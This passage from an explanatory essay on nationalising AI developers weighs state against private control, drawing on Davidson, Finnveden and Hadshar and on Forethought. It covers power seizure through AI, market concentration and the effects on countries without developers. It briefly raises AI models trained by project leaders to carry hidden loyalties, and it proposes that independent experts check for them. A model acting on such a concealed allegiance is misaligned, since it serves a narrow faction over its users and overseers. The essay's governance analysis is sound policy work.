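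A single state project makes exclusive access more likely because no other developer would have a comparable system to detect or resist abuse. This argument depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2026, including systems that can replace soldiers, so it has little bearing on the effects of nationalising AI today. But institutions built now could still be in place when such AI arrives, and a government with overwhelming power could ignore rules that once bound it.

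Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to seize power, and avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks. Independent experts should also check models for hidden loyalties. These measures would be useful whoever owned the developers.

### Whether private control is safer

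Company executives could abuse the same technology. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider the leaders of AI projects the most likely source of hidden loyalties, because they control how their systems are trained. Voters cannot remove a chief executive at the next election, as they can a president. Anyone who opposes a state monopoly over the most capable AI should therefore oppose a private one too.

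This reply is strongest if the market is heading towards a single developer. Nationalising the only remaining developer would change who held the power more than how concentrated it was, whereas merging several competing developers would remove existing checks. Forethought doubts that one company must win, since two can survive as long as the revenue from AI is more than double the cost of developing it. If one did pull far ahead, the government could limit its lead by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model.

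Governments can get some of the benefits of centralisation without a single owner. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies that would adapt and sell them. Another option is to keep several developers but require each to get approval before training a much more capable system. This second option has a clear advantage over nationalisation for a government that is unsure which risks are greatest, because merging developers later is easier than separating them after one project has taken everyone's staff and computers.

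### Countries with no developer to take over

Most countries have no leading AI developer to nationalise, but nationalisation in the United States would still affect them. Competing companies have a strong reason to sell their best models abroad, while a state project might withhold its models from other countries for security reasons. Britain and Canada lost access to American nuclear research in 1946, and the June 2026 order to Anthropic was meant to keep its most advanced models from foreign nationals.

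These countries could protect themselves by keeping copies of open-weight models, using several foreign suppliers and owning enough data centres to run essential services. They could also ask for a share in a joint project, which would give more countries a say in how the AI is used. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores how governments might develop such AI together. The governments would first have to agree on who could use the models, who could switch them off and what would happen if a member left.
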